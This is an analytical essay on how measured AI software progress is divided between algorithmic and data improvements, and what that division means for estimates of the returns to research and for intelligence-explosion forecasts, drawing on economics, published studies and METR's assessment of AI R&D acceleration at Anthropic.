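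The origin test helps least with these traces. The stronger model got its ability from compute, training methods, human text and practice tasks, so asking what produced the traces only raises the same question about that model. For Qwen3, the question goes back at least two steps, because Qwen2.5 models wrote much of its synthetic text and had learned from an earlier mixture of sources.

Self-play looks algorithmic on the first two tests. A rival with the rules of Go, DeepMind's description and enough compute could copy AlphaGo Zero without any of its games. To copy Absolute Zero, a rival would also need a similar pretrained model.

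The freezing test groups self-play with distillation. AlphaGo Zero generates its training games using its own network and search. If that network were frozen, the search would still find better moves than the network alone, so a new network could learn something from the games. Progress would then stop. The test therefore helps judge whether a gain can continue, but it doesn't separate algorithms from data.

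Copying is the best of the three for sorting gains. Outsiders can sometimes check the answer by trying to reproduce a result from its published description, and the answer bears directly on how quickly rivals can catch up. But it also depends on what rivals already have, so a label such as "data progress" may be correct one year and wrong the next.

### The same problem in economics

Economists have had a similar argument since the 1950s. In growth accounting, they explain a country's growth by the growth of its capital and labour, and call whatever is left over the residual:

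g_A = g_Y − s_K · g_K − s_L · g_L

Here g_Y, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, s_K and s_L are the shares of capital and labour in national income, and g_A is the residual. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital receives 30% of income. Capital then accounts for 1.2 percentage points of growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves a residual of 1.1 points.

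Robert Solow introduced this method in 1957 and called the residual "technical change". According to *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, Solow used the term as shorthand for "any kind of shift in the production function", meaning any change in how much output the same inputs yield. The economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual "a measure of our ignorance". AI researchers have used "algorithmic progress" in the same way, as a specific-sounding name for all the progress that compute didn't explain.

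In 1967, Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued that most of the residual would disappear if economists measured the inputs properly. For example, an hour of work by a trained engineer should count as more input than an hour by someone with no training. If a country educates its workers and economists count only hours, the benefit of education ends up in the residual and looks like technical change.

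Leaving out the generator's compute is the same kind of error. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens and colleagues compare two small models that passed 15% on MMLU-Pro. Google's Flan-UL2 took about 10^23.1 FLOP and NVIDIA's later Minitron 4B about 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. The paper attributes the reduction in roughly equal parts to progress that all developers shared and to advantages of particular developers. But NVIDIA made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what remained to imitate the original. Since 10^21.4 FLOP is enough to train a model of the original's size on only about 28 billion tokens, the figure can't include the original's training. If the original trained on more than about 1.4 trillion tokens, then Minitron took more compute than Flan-UL2 when that training is counted in full.

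Correcting for the quality of text is harder. Economists can use wages to weight different kinds of labour, assuming that employers pay workers what their work adds to output. Dhawan and Gerdes (1997) list this among the assumptions behind Solow's method, and point out that any departure from them ends up in the residual as measurement error. Solow wrote decades later that using income shares as weights had been uncomfortable even at the time. Most training text has no price, so the only way to find out how much better one token is than another is to train on both. AI researchers can at least run that experiment, whereas economists cannot rerun the economy of 1957 with the machines of 1947.

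*Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* explains that the residual measures a pure shift in technology only if firms compete and doubling all inputs exactly doubles output. The residual fails a test of these conditions in many industries, and the leading explanation is that larger firms get more output from each unit of input and have market power. The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found cause a closely parallel problem, because they can make growth in compute look like new invention.

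Economists also distinguish embodied technical change, which comes inside new equipment, from change that spreads as knowledge. A factory has to install a faster loom to benefit from it, but can adopt a better way of organizing its work without buying anything. Reasoning traces are embodied in this sense, because a student model gets a stronger model's ability only through a particular set of texts. An accountant could legitimately treat the faster loom as more capital or as better technology, as long as nobody counts the improvement twice. Synthetic data can likewise be treated as data progress or algorithmic progress, on the same condition.

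The comparison fails for reuse. A loom can work in only one factory at a time and wears out, so its owner can spread its cost over a known number of years of output. A dataset can train any number of models at once, at almost no extra cost, without being used up. In that respect it resembles an idea more than a machine. As a result, there is no natural way to divide a generator's compute among its students, and secrecy and contracts, not physical scarcity, keep a good dataset from spreading to every lab.

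Data does lose value in other ways. A model gains less from each additional pass over the same text, and practice tasks stop being useful once models can solve them all. A lab can therefore reuse its data for every other model it trains, but it still needs new data to keep improving its best one.

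## How the rule for dividing credit changes the measured trend

Two researchers can agree on what counts as data and accept the same experimental results, but still disagree about how fast training methods are improving because they divide credit differently. The joint gain from better data and better methods is usually larger or smaller than the product of the separate gains. An attribution rule is a stated procedure for dividing that difference between data and methods.

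Every rule starts from the same three compute-equivalent gains over the old method and old data: d for the new data alone, m for the new method alone, and j for the two together. Four rules are worth comparing:

1. Credit data first. Data gets d, and the method gets whatever is left, j/d.
2. Credit the method first. The method gets m, and data gets j/m.
3. Average over both orders. Data gets √(d × j/m), and the method gets √(m × j/d).
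4. Report the interaction separately. Data gets d, the method gets m, and the estimate also lists an interaction factor, i = j/(d × m).

Gains multiply, so a share of the credit is a ratio of logarithms. If the total gain is a factor of j and the rule assigns data a factor of d, data's share is log d / log j.

Researchers often estimate how much one cause contributed and attribute the remainder to another. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) does this with compute. In its experiments, professionals did consulting, data analysis and management tasks using language models, and newer models cut the time per task by about 8.3% a year. The paper attributes part of this reduction to increased training compute and calls the rest algorithmic progress. It defines the rest to include "user learning", so people getting better at working with a model would count as algorithmic progress.

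### Gains that overlap

In Patel and Han's small-scale experiment, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, and both together gave about a 15-fold gain. The natural logarithms of these three gains are 2.48, 1.31 and 2.71. The division of the joint gain below is this report's own calculation.

If data gets credit first, it accounts for 12.0-fold of the 15-fold total gain, or 92% on a log scale (2.48/2.71). Recipes get the remaining 15/12.0, or 1.25-fold over six years, which is 1.04-fold a year. If recipes get credit first, they keep their full 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24-fold a year, and data gets the remaining 15/3.7, or 4.1-fold.

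| Rule | Data's gain | Data's share | Recipes' gain | Recipes' gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0× | 92% | 1.25× | 1.04× |
| Recipes first | 4.1× | 52% | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Average of both orders | 7.0× | 72% | 2.2× | 1.14× |
| Interaction separate (0.34×) | 12.0× | 92% | 3.7× | 1.24× |

The same training runs support estimates that recipes improve by 4% or by 24% a year, depending on the rule for dividing credit. Data gets at least half the credit under every rule, but "mostly data" describes a 92% share much better than a 52% share.

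In the last row, the shares are 92% for data, 48% for recipes and −40% for the interaction. The negative share means that multiplying the separate gains would overstate the combined gain.

Whichever cause is credited second also absorbs the measurement error. Patel and Han's range for the joint rate, one standard deviation either way, compounds to between 11-fold and 20-fold over six years. If data is credited first with its full 12.0-fold gain, recipes could have improved by a factor of anywhere from 0.98 to 1.09 per year. The low end would mean that six years of research made recipes slightly worse, which is hard to believe.

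Gundlach and colleagues used a different rule for their account of progress since 2012. The separate gains from each improvement multiplied to more than the joint gain, so they scaled down the gains from the smaller improvements in proportion to their logarithms. Applied to Patel and Han's results, the same rule would credit data with 66% of the joint gain and leave recipes with a 1.17-fold gain a year. The rule is easy to apply to a long list of inventions, but it gives no credit to an improvement that produces no gain on its own, even if all the others depend on it.

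### Gains that need each other

The invented example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) had a gain of 1.2 from new environments alone, 1.5 from RLVR alone, and 10 from both. The rules divide it like this:

| Rule | Environments' share | RLVR's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments first | 8% | 92% | – |
| RLVR first | 82% | 18% | – |
| Average of both orders | 45% | 55% | – |
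| Interaction separate (5.6×) | 8% | 18% | 74% |

Environments get 8% of the credit when counted first and 82% when counted last. In Patel and Han's experiment, by contrast, data got the most credit when counted first.

When two improvements overlap, whichever comes first gets the credit for the effect they share. For example, a filter that removes junk pages and an optimizer that handles junk better both reduce the harm from junk, so the second has less left to fix. When two improvements need each other, the first can do little alone, and the second gets credit for its own effect and for everything it makes possible in the first.

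Data's credit is log d if it comes first and log d + log i if it comes last, where i is the interaction factor. Coming last therefore lowers data's credit if i is below 1, because log i is then negative, raises it if i is above 1, and leaves it unchanged if i is exactly 1.

Li and colleagues' work on filtering web text provides a real example. Their filter and better training settings together raised a model's MMLU score by 12.9 points. The filter added 3.8 of those points (29%) with the old settings and 12.8 (99%) with the better ones. Some of this difference probably reflects the test's guessing floor, but a paper that reported only one of the two comparisons would still give a misleading idea of what the filter contributed.

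Experiments that remove improvements one at a time can also be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer and replaced single parts with older versions, which measures each part's gain when it is added last. The separate gains for four parts multiply to a factor of 3.55, but replacing all four at once showed a combined gain of only 1.33.

The joint gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains, which points to parts that need each other rather than parts that overlap. Each part's gain was measured by adding that part last, which makes the gain too large when parts need each other and too small when they overlap. This fits the explanation that Gundlach and colleagues suggest. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit it.

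To see how strong the effect could be, suppose there were only two parts and removing either one divided the total gain by 1.9. Adding just one of them to the old design would then give a gain of 1.33/1.9, or 0.7, which is a loss, even though adding both would be an improvement. The real effect may be much weaker. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55.

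### Averaging over every order

The average of both orders is the simplest case of the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For n causes, the credit for cause i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other causes, including the empty set. v(S) is the logarithm of the gain that the causes in S produce together, so the second bracket is what cause i adds to them. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the causes in S come before i. With two causes, data's credit is log d + ½ log i, where d is data's own gain and i now stands for the interaction. The other cause also gets its own gain and half of the interaction.

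*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable causes get equal credit, a cause that never adds anything gets none, and the credits for two separate problems can be added together. These conditions are sensible, but none concerns which cause came first or made the other possible.

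In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used the Shapley value to divide credit for progress on ImageNet. They fitted a formula that predicts an image classifier's accuracy from its training compute, its number of training images and its year. To compare an old model with a new one, they swapped the old values for the new ones one at a time, in all six possible orders, and averaged what each swap added.

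| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | More images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI summarizes the overall result as roughly 45% from compute, 45% from algorithms and 10% from data. "Data" here means only the number of images. The formula has no term for their quality, so any benefit from cleaner labels would count as algorithmic.

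In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues followed the same approach and credited 60% to 95% of the improvement to scale. They attributed 81% of the improvement between a 2012 model and GPT-3 to larger models and datasets, and 19% to better efficiency. But by their headline estimates, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023 while physical compute grew about a millionfold. In logarithms, that gives efficiency 42% of the growth in effective compute.

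The 19% and 42% figures cover slightly different periods, but the bigger difference is in their units. The 19% is a share of the fall in perplexity (the exponential of the loss), and the 42% is a share of a logarithm of compute. To interpret such a percentage, a reader therefore needs to know its unit as well as the rule for dividing credit. Erdil and Besiroglu checked for this problem by repeating their calculation with log-odds in place of accuracy, and their shares changed by at most a few percentage points.

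The Shapley value also depends on how finely an analyst divides the causes. Suppose RLVR consists of two inventions, a learning algorithm and the software to run it at scale, and neither works without the other. Listing them separately changes nothing about the lab or its models, but it lowers the environments' share of the hypothetical tenfold gain from 45% to 33%, because the environments now come last in only a third of the orders. An analyst can therefore make data look less important by splitting the method into more parts.

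Another objection is that some orders never happened. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) deals with this for individual training examples. An example made by altering an old one gets credit only for what it adds to the original dataset. The same idea suits rewritten web pages, which can't exist before the pages they are based on.

Order of arrival gives a less definite answer for RLVR, because some environments came before it and others came after. Programming contests had published problems long before RLVR, so with the invented numbers those environments would get 8% of the credit. Labs bought most of their custom environments after RLVR had proved itself, so those would get 82%.

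### The same method with a better generator every year

Synthetic data raises a problem that none of these rules solves, because the cause itself is ambiguous. In this example, with invented numbers, a lab trains a student model every year with the same code and compute, on text produced with the same prompts and filter. Only the generator changes. Its design stays the same, but each year's generator is trained with four times as much compute as the previous one.

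| Year | Generator's training compute | Student's training compute | Student's gain over web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 2.0× |
| 2 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 3.0× |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 4.5× |

The students get 1.5 times as efficient every year. What to call this depends on what the analyst holds fixed:

- A trend study compares students with equal training compute and attributes the remaining improvement to the date. It reports algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold a year.
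- An experimenter trains one student recipe on all three years' text. Only the text differs, so the result is data progress of 1.5-fold a year and no progress in recipes.
- An accountant treats the generator's compute as an input. Every fourfold increase in it buys a 1.5-fold gain, which explains the whole trend and leaves no software progress of either kind. The gain is a delayed return on compute that the lab spent earlier, when it trained the generator.

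Nobody in this example invented anything. All three calculations are correct, but only the accountant's shows that the gains will stop if the lab stops building larger generators. The accountant has to treat the generator's compute as a separate input, because adding all of it to each student's own compute would make efficiency appear to fall every year, from 0.18 to 0.03.

A real generator improves through better methods and better text as well as more compute. The student's improvement therefore comes partly from last year's algorithmic and data progress, along with the returns to compute. The analyst has to divide credit for the generator's improvement before dividing credit for the student's, using the same rules for both.

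For rewritten web pages, the yearly gain is probably far below 1.5-fold. Hugging Face came close to testing this when it kept one prompt, which turns pages into tutorials, and upgraded the generator from Qwen 1.5 to 2, 2.5 and then 3. The student models' scores rose consistently, but only slightly. Hugging Face also cites SwallowMath-v2, a project on mathematical text that found no benefit from replacing a 30-billion-parameter rewriter with a 235-billion-parameter one. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that a generator's quality doesn't predict how useful its rewrites are.

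Kang and colleagues also kept the prompts and source pages fixed, and found no benefit from using a 70-billion-parameter generator instead of an 8-billion-parameter one. But rewritten text made up at most 20% of the training mixture in that test, and each student trained on only 5 billion tokens, so even a much better generator could have improved the students only slightly. A large yearly gain is more likely to come from worked solutions to hard problems.

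### What a published estimate should disclose

The rule for dividing credit between algorithms and data can't change their combined gain. Patel and Han's joint gain is about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, whether data gets 52% of the credit or 92%. Disagreement over the shares is therefore no reason to doubt the overall rate of software progress.

The total does change with the performance target. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved about every 20 days. Older designs could hardly reach 88% with any amount of compute, so almost all of the improvement at that level counts as algorithmic.

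The measured trend also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain in a month works out to a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, per year.

Someone who publishes a split between data and methods should therefore state:

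- the gain from each cause alone and the joint gain, so that readers can apply another rule
- the rule, the order if it has one, and the unit
- the test, the score and the compute budget at which the comparison holds
- the old recipe and old data that serve as the reference
- which side filtering, rewriting and RL environments fall on
- whether the compute includes training the generator, running it, and writing text that the lab later discarded
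- which models the estimate leaves out, and why

The first item matters most because the other rules follow from its three numbers. Papers often give only one gain per improvement, so readers can't tell whether the improvements overlap or depend on each other.

Ho and colleagues set a good example in their 2025 study of benchmark scores by stating that their main estimate excludes distilled models and explaining why. They also show how the result depends on which models define the frontier. With one family of LLaMA models as the reference, efficiency rises 20-fold a year if the frontier consists of the most capable models, and 30-fold if it consists of the models with the best algorithms and data for their compute.

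### An experiment that could measure the parts

The results that Niklaus and colleagues published are enough for a small test of the rules on synthetic data. They tried two rewriting prompts, each with a 1-billion and a 4-billion-parameter generator, and trained the same kind of student on the output. These are the students' average scores:

| Prompt | 1B generator | 4B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Guided rewrite (older) | 13.72 | 14.58 |
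| Mathematics problems (newer) | 15.31 | 15.06 |

Changing the prompt and switching to a larger generator together raise the score by 1.34 points. If the generator change is counted first, it accounts for 0.86 points, or 64% of the gain. If the prompt change is counted first, the larger generator lowers the score by 0.25 points, a share of −19%. That drop is within the noise between runs, so the second share is best read as roughly zero. The generator's effect depends too much on the prompt for a single percentage to describe it.

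A fuller experiment would cross three factors: the generator's vintage, the generation method (prompts and filters) and the student's training recipe. With an old and a new version of each, that makes eight combinations. It could work like this:

1. Take one fixed collection of source pages and problems. Produce four datasets of equal size, one for each pairing of generator and generation method, and record all the compute used, including for discarded text.
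2. Train students on each dataset with both the old and the new recipe, at several compute budgets and with several random seeds.
3. Train students on the source material alone with both recipes, to show what synthetic text adds.
4. Use the scores of the all-old combination at different budgets to convert every other result into a compute-equivalent gain.

The logarithm of the joint gain then splits into seven parts:

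log j = G + M + R + GM + GR + MR + GMR

G, M and R are the effects of upgrading only the generator, only the generation method and only the student's recipe, respectively. GM, GR and MR are the interactions between two factors, and GMR is the interaction of all three (GM is a label, not G times M). Readers could apply whichever rule they prefer to these seven numbers. Under the Shapley value, for example, the generator's share is G + ½GM + ½GR + ⅓GMR.

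To identify delayed returns to compute, the experiment needs more than two versions of the generator. One upgrade should keep the old generator's design and training text but use more training compute, and another should use a newer design and training text with the same compute. Niklaus and colleagues compared generators of different sizes, and Hugging Face compared generations of Qwen, but neither comparison separates the effect of the generator's compute from that of the rest of its recipe.

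At small scale, the experiment needs a manageable amount of computing. Testing eight combinations at four budgets with three seeds each takes 96 training runs, and Hugging Face ran 90 experiments with 12.7 GPU-years of computing. Noise is a bigger problem. If scores vary by about 0.3 points from run to run, reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes around 35 runs per combination. The generator's effect is likely to be much larger for worked solutions than for rewritten web pages, so an experiment with worked solutions would be more informative.

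## What the division means for forecasts

A forecast of total ability needs only the overall rate of software progress, as long as that rate continues. Suppose one lab gets a 2-fold gain a year from data and a 1.5-fold gain from methods, while another gets 1.5-fold from data and 2-fold from methods. Both improve 3-fold a year and will be 243 times as efficient after five years. But if data progress stops after the second year, the five-year gain is 30-fold for the first lab and 72-fold for the second.

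Some forecasts need only the total efficiency gain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that software efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI automates AI research, before reaching a limit. Because effective compute has recently grown about 10-fold a year, the paper equates this with 6 to 16 years of progress. That conversion is the same whether the gains come from data or algorithms.

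Forecasting how quickly those gains would arrive is harder. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, which provides more or better AI researchers, who improve the software faster still. Whether progress accelerates this way depends on how much extra research effort contributes, and that amount may differ between data and methods.

### The returns to research

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill use the Jones model, which economists developed to explain growth in the whole economy. Leaving out a constant, it can be written like this:

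dA/dt = A^(1−β) · F(L, K)^λ

A is software efficiency, L is research labour, K is the compute available for experiments, and F is the effective research input that labour and compute produce together. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves, and λ sets how much a larger research input speeds up progress. The returns to research are r = λ/β, so doubling the research input eventually multiplies software efficiency by 2^r.

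To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose AI does all the research, so that F grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each improvement speeds up the next. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

Ho and Whitfill estimate r by assuming that software has improved at a constant rate. The growing research input must then exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which gives:

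r = g_A / (ε · g_K + (1 − ε) · g_L)

The growth rates are in natural logarithms. Software progress, g_A, is 1.1, or 3-fold a year. Compute, g_K, grows at 1.3 (3.7-fold) and staff, g_L, at 0.85 (2.3-fold), both based on OpenAI. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which F rises when compute rises by 1%. Ho and Whitfill set it at 0.67, based on compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, which makes compute's share 59%. A broader count of costs makes it about 75%.

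With these inputs, r is 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. Estimates of r based on the number of research papers are above 1, but very uncertain.

Treating F as proportional to A is also a problem, because software progress can multiply the number of AI researchers without supplying more chips for their experiments. If K stays fixed, F grows only as A^(1−ε), so (1 − ε) × r has to exceed 1. This cuts every estimate to a third of its previous value.

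The table repeats the calculation with Ho's more recent guess of 10-fold software progress a year, and then with only the algorithmic share of that progress. The shares come from the small-scale grid of recipes and corpora, where methods got 48% of the credit when counted first and 28% when averaged over both orders. The results are illustrative because nobody knows the shares for frontier models.

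| Software progress counted | g_A | r | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 3-fold a year | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| All of 10-fold a year | 2.30 | 2.00 | 0.66 |
| 48% of 10-fold | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 28% of 10-fold | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.18 |

Ho, writing for Epoch AI, expects the faster rate to raise r several-fold. In this formula it only doubles r, because r depends on the logarithm of the rate. That still puts r well above the threshold of 1, but leaving out data brings it back below. With compute fixed, r stays below 1 in every row. Software would then have to improve more than 30-fold a year for r to exceed 1, which is within Ho's 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

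The estimate of r for methods leaves out data's contribution to progress but still counts the staff and compute that went into data work. If labs always devoted the same fraction of their effort to data, this doesn't change the denominator, because the denominator contains growth rates and effort on methods grew just as fast as the total. If data's share of effort has been rising, effort on methods grew more slowly than the total, and r for methods is higher than the table shows.

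The adjustment for fixed compute is at least as uncertain as the one for data. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied four leading labs from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite results from two versions of their model. Researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute in one version, but hardly at all in the other, which assumes that useful experiments have to be close to the size of frontier training runs. Scale-dependent gains also call for caution because they came partly from larger training runs rather than research.

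After weighing these points, Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely, and gives about a 15% chance of something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

### Why data progress might slow down

The data progress in the grid came mostly from filtering web text, and a better filter can only find good pages that people have already written. At some point, filtering will have kept nearly all the useful pages and removed the junk.

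Labs can pay experts for new data, but that takes money and time. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year. They spend tens of billions on compute, though some guesses put data generation at about 20% of that compute. More money doesn't always help, because the supply of good experts can be limited. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, faces this limit in hiring experts in attacking AI systems, whom it needs to build RL environments that train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input. McIntyre warns that going too fast will "just produce slop".

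Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, makes the stronger objection in the same article that some of the data needed to automate AI research doesn't exist yet, because it consists of experience in people's heads or the results of studies nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, Reed would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt, and more time to learn how to use the recordings. He thinks such delays could add several years to an intelligence explosion.

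Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in September 2026, adds that labs would face a limit on data quality even with unlimited experts. His human-quality ceiling is roughly the quality of the best data that labs can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. A recording of an expert designing an experiment is at the ceiling, and a typical student's attempt is below it. Labs can filter out data far below the ceiling, and they can get data close to it by hiring experts, as OpenAI reportedly did when it had former investment bankers build financial models. Neither method can raise quality above the ceiling. To do that, a lab has to create better examples than any that exist, for instance by having a model think for a long time about each one.

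Davidson also describes a "paradigm tax". Models know how to work with transformers because they trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about them. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. A person might learn the new design from one good paper, but current models need far more examples. A model could therefore match human researchers on today's methods and fall behind them again after inventing its own. In the terms used earlier, the paradigm tax is a shortage of coverage, whereas the ceiling limits quality.

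### Data work that models could do

Ryan Greenblatt points out that automated researchers could run the kind of experiments that led to better corpora, probably much faster than people do. The kind of work that produced past data progress may therefore speed up when AI takes over research.

Faster filtering could speed up progress, but it would also use up the remaining gains sooner because it doesn't make the web any bigger. For progress to last, models have to create data as well as sort it, and the evidence on that is mixed. Training on rewritten web pages helped in many experiments, but using better models to rewrite them added little, which suggests that most of the gain comes only once. Having models practice on tasks where their answers can be reliably checked looks more promising.

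Reinforcement learning already produces better data than humans can in some areas, such as Go. AI research suits this approach fairly well. A lab can watch its models do this research, see where they fail and build exercises for those weaknesses. Much of the work also has measurable results, although judgement about which experiments to run is hard to score.

Davidson expects labs to deal with the paradigm tax in similar ways. Models could write a large and varied set of examples for each new technique, or labs could find training methods that learn from fewer examples. Once models learn as efficiently as people, a short write-up would be enough to teach them a technique, and the tax would disappear. Davidson still expects some delay because writing the examples takes compute that today's research doesn't need, and synthetic text is often less effective than human text.

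### Is the handicap the same at every stage?

Davidson concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Losing human examples makes each later step harder by about the same amount. If each step would have been shorter than the one before, that remains true when every step takes 50% longer.

The arithmetic is right only if the handicap stays constant. The next table shows invented times, in months, for successive doublings of software efficiency. Without a handicap, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, which corresponds to r = 1.2 if β is 1. The handicaps begin at the second doubling, when the lab passes the human-quality ceiling.

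| Doubling | No handicap | Always 50% longer | 50% longer at first, then 20% worse each time | Three extra months each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 5.2 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| 4th | 4.0 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| 10th | 1.7 | 2.6 | 11.1 | 4.7 |

With a constant handicap, progress slows once and then accelerates again, as Davidson says. It doesn't regain its earlier speed until the fourth doubling, so a forecaster who saw the slowdown could easily conclude that the explosion had failed. With a growing handicap, each doubling takes longer than the last. In this example, a handicap that grows by about 15% per doubling is enough to cancel the acceleration. In the Jones model, a constant handicap changes only the constant in front of the equation, while a growing one acts like a larger β and so lowers r.

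A fixed delay matters more as doublings get shorter. Three months of collecting data adds about 57% to the time the second doubling takes, but 174% to the tenth. Progress still accelerates, but no doubling can take less than three months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that capability can't become infinite in a finite time if each round of feedback takes a fixed time, however large the improvements are. Work that depends on real-world results, such as Reed's example of chip manufacturing, is likely to have such delays.

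The handicap could also shrink, because better models may be more skilled at writing problems and checking answers, and the paradigm tax falls as they learn from fewer examples. Davidson's assumption of a constant handicap is therefore a reasonable middle case, but little evidence favors it over a growing or shrinking one.

A more serious weakness is that Davidson's argument applies only if you already expected acceleration, and that expectation rests on estimates of r from years when labs were still raising their data towards the human ceiling. Davidson acknowledges that forecasts based on those years, including Davidson's own, may be too aggressive if data improvement becomes much harder. If most of the measured progress came from human text and expertise that labs can't draw on again, r for everything else might have been below 1 all along, as in the last row of the earlier table. In that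 case, there would have been no reason to expect acceleration even before accounting for data shortages.

Davidson's best answer is that labs are already close to the ceiling in many areas. If software progress hasn't slowed there, the effect is probably small. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

### Inside or outside the feedback loop

This kind of forecast depends less on whether a gain counts as data or algorithm than on whether AI research can keep producing it. If a model can write training data for a better successor, and the successor can do the same, the data is part of the feedback loop and its contribution should count towards r. If the data depends on experts, customers or machines in the real world, it is an outside input, like chips. It can still speed up progress, but it won't grow automatically as the models improve.

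| Source of improvement | Inside the loop? |
|---|---|
| Better filters for existing text | Yes, until the stock of good text runs out |
| Practice on tasks that models write and check | Yes, where the checks are reliable |
| Expert demonstrations and expert-built environments | No, until models can replace the experts |
| Records of work in factories, hospitals and offices | No |
| Distillation from a rival's stronger model | No, and it can't take the leading lab further ahead |

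If software improves 10-fold a year, at least half of the progress (on a log scale) has to be inside the loop for r to reach 1. Suppose methods account for 28% of the progress and data for 72%. If models could take over half of the data work, 64% of the progress would be inside the loop and r would be 1.28. If they could take over none of it, r would be 0.56. Two forecasters who accept the same split between data and methods could therefore still disagree about whether to expect an explosion, because they differ on how much of the data work models could take over.

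Data gains inside the loop may make an explosion more likely than algorithmic gains of the same size. Ho notes that data improvements may depend less on ever larger training runs, so building better RL environments might be enough to cause an explosion. But data improvements could also depend on scale, and generating data takes compute.

The answer also depends on which abilities the forecast covers. A lab can itself produce and check much of the data for AI research, but it has no hospital or law firm to supply data on medical or legal work. Davidson expects that efficient learning methods developed on digital tasks would carry over to other work, as the transformer carried over from text to images and sound. If so, a modest amount of real-world data would be enough. A thousand people recording their work for four months would provide over 300 years of experience in a job. But companies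 may refuse to share such records, and the results of work on cars or medicines take time to appear. An explosion in AI research could therefore come years before similar progress elsewhere.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best recent evidence on AI's contribution to research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses of the benchmarks, and including other labs' models reduced it to 1.4 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed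 about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Some progress comes from growing compute, which AI doesn't speed up, so software has to improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Good ideas then run out sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps 10. If compute matters more, as Ho and Whitfill assume, the figure would be 8 to 27 even before accounting for ideas running out sooner.

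Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's figure surprisingly well. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship 8 times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Neither number measures research progress directly, and both are consistent with a large increase in labour producing a much smaller increase in the pace of improvement.

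METR's finding is also indirect evidence about data. If progress depended mainly on scarce human experts, faster AI labour could hardly have doubled it. This suggests that much of the data work at Anthropic is already inside the loop, or that data matters less than the grid implies. But the evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, where models can produce and check their own training data. It gives much less reason to expect the same for messy work.

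METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how thoroughly the analysis covered data.

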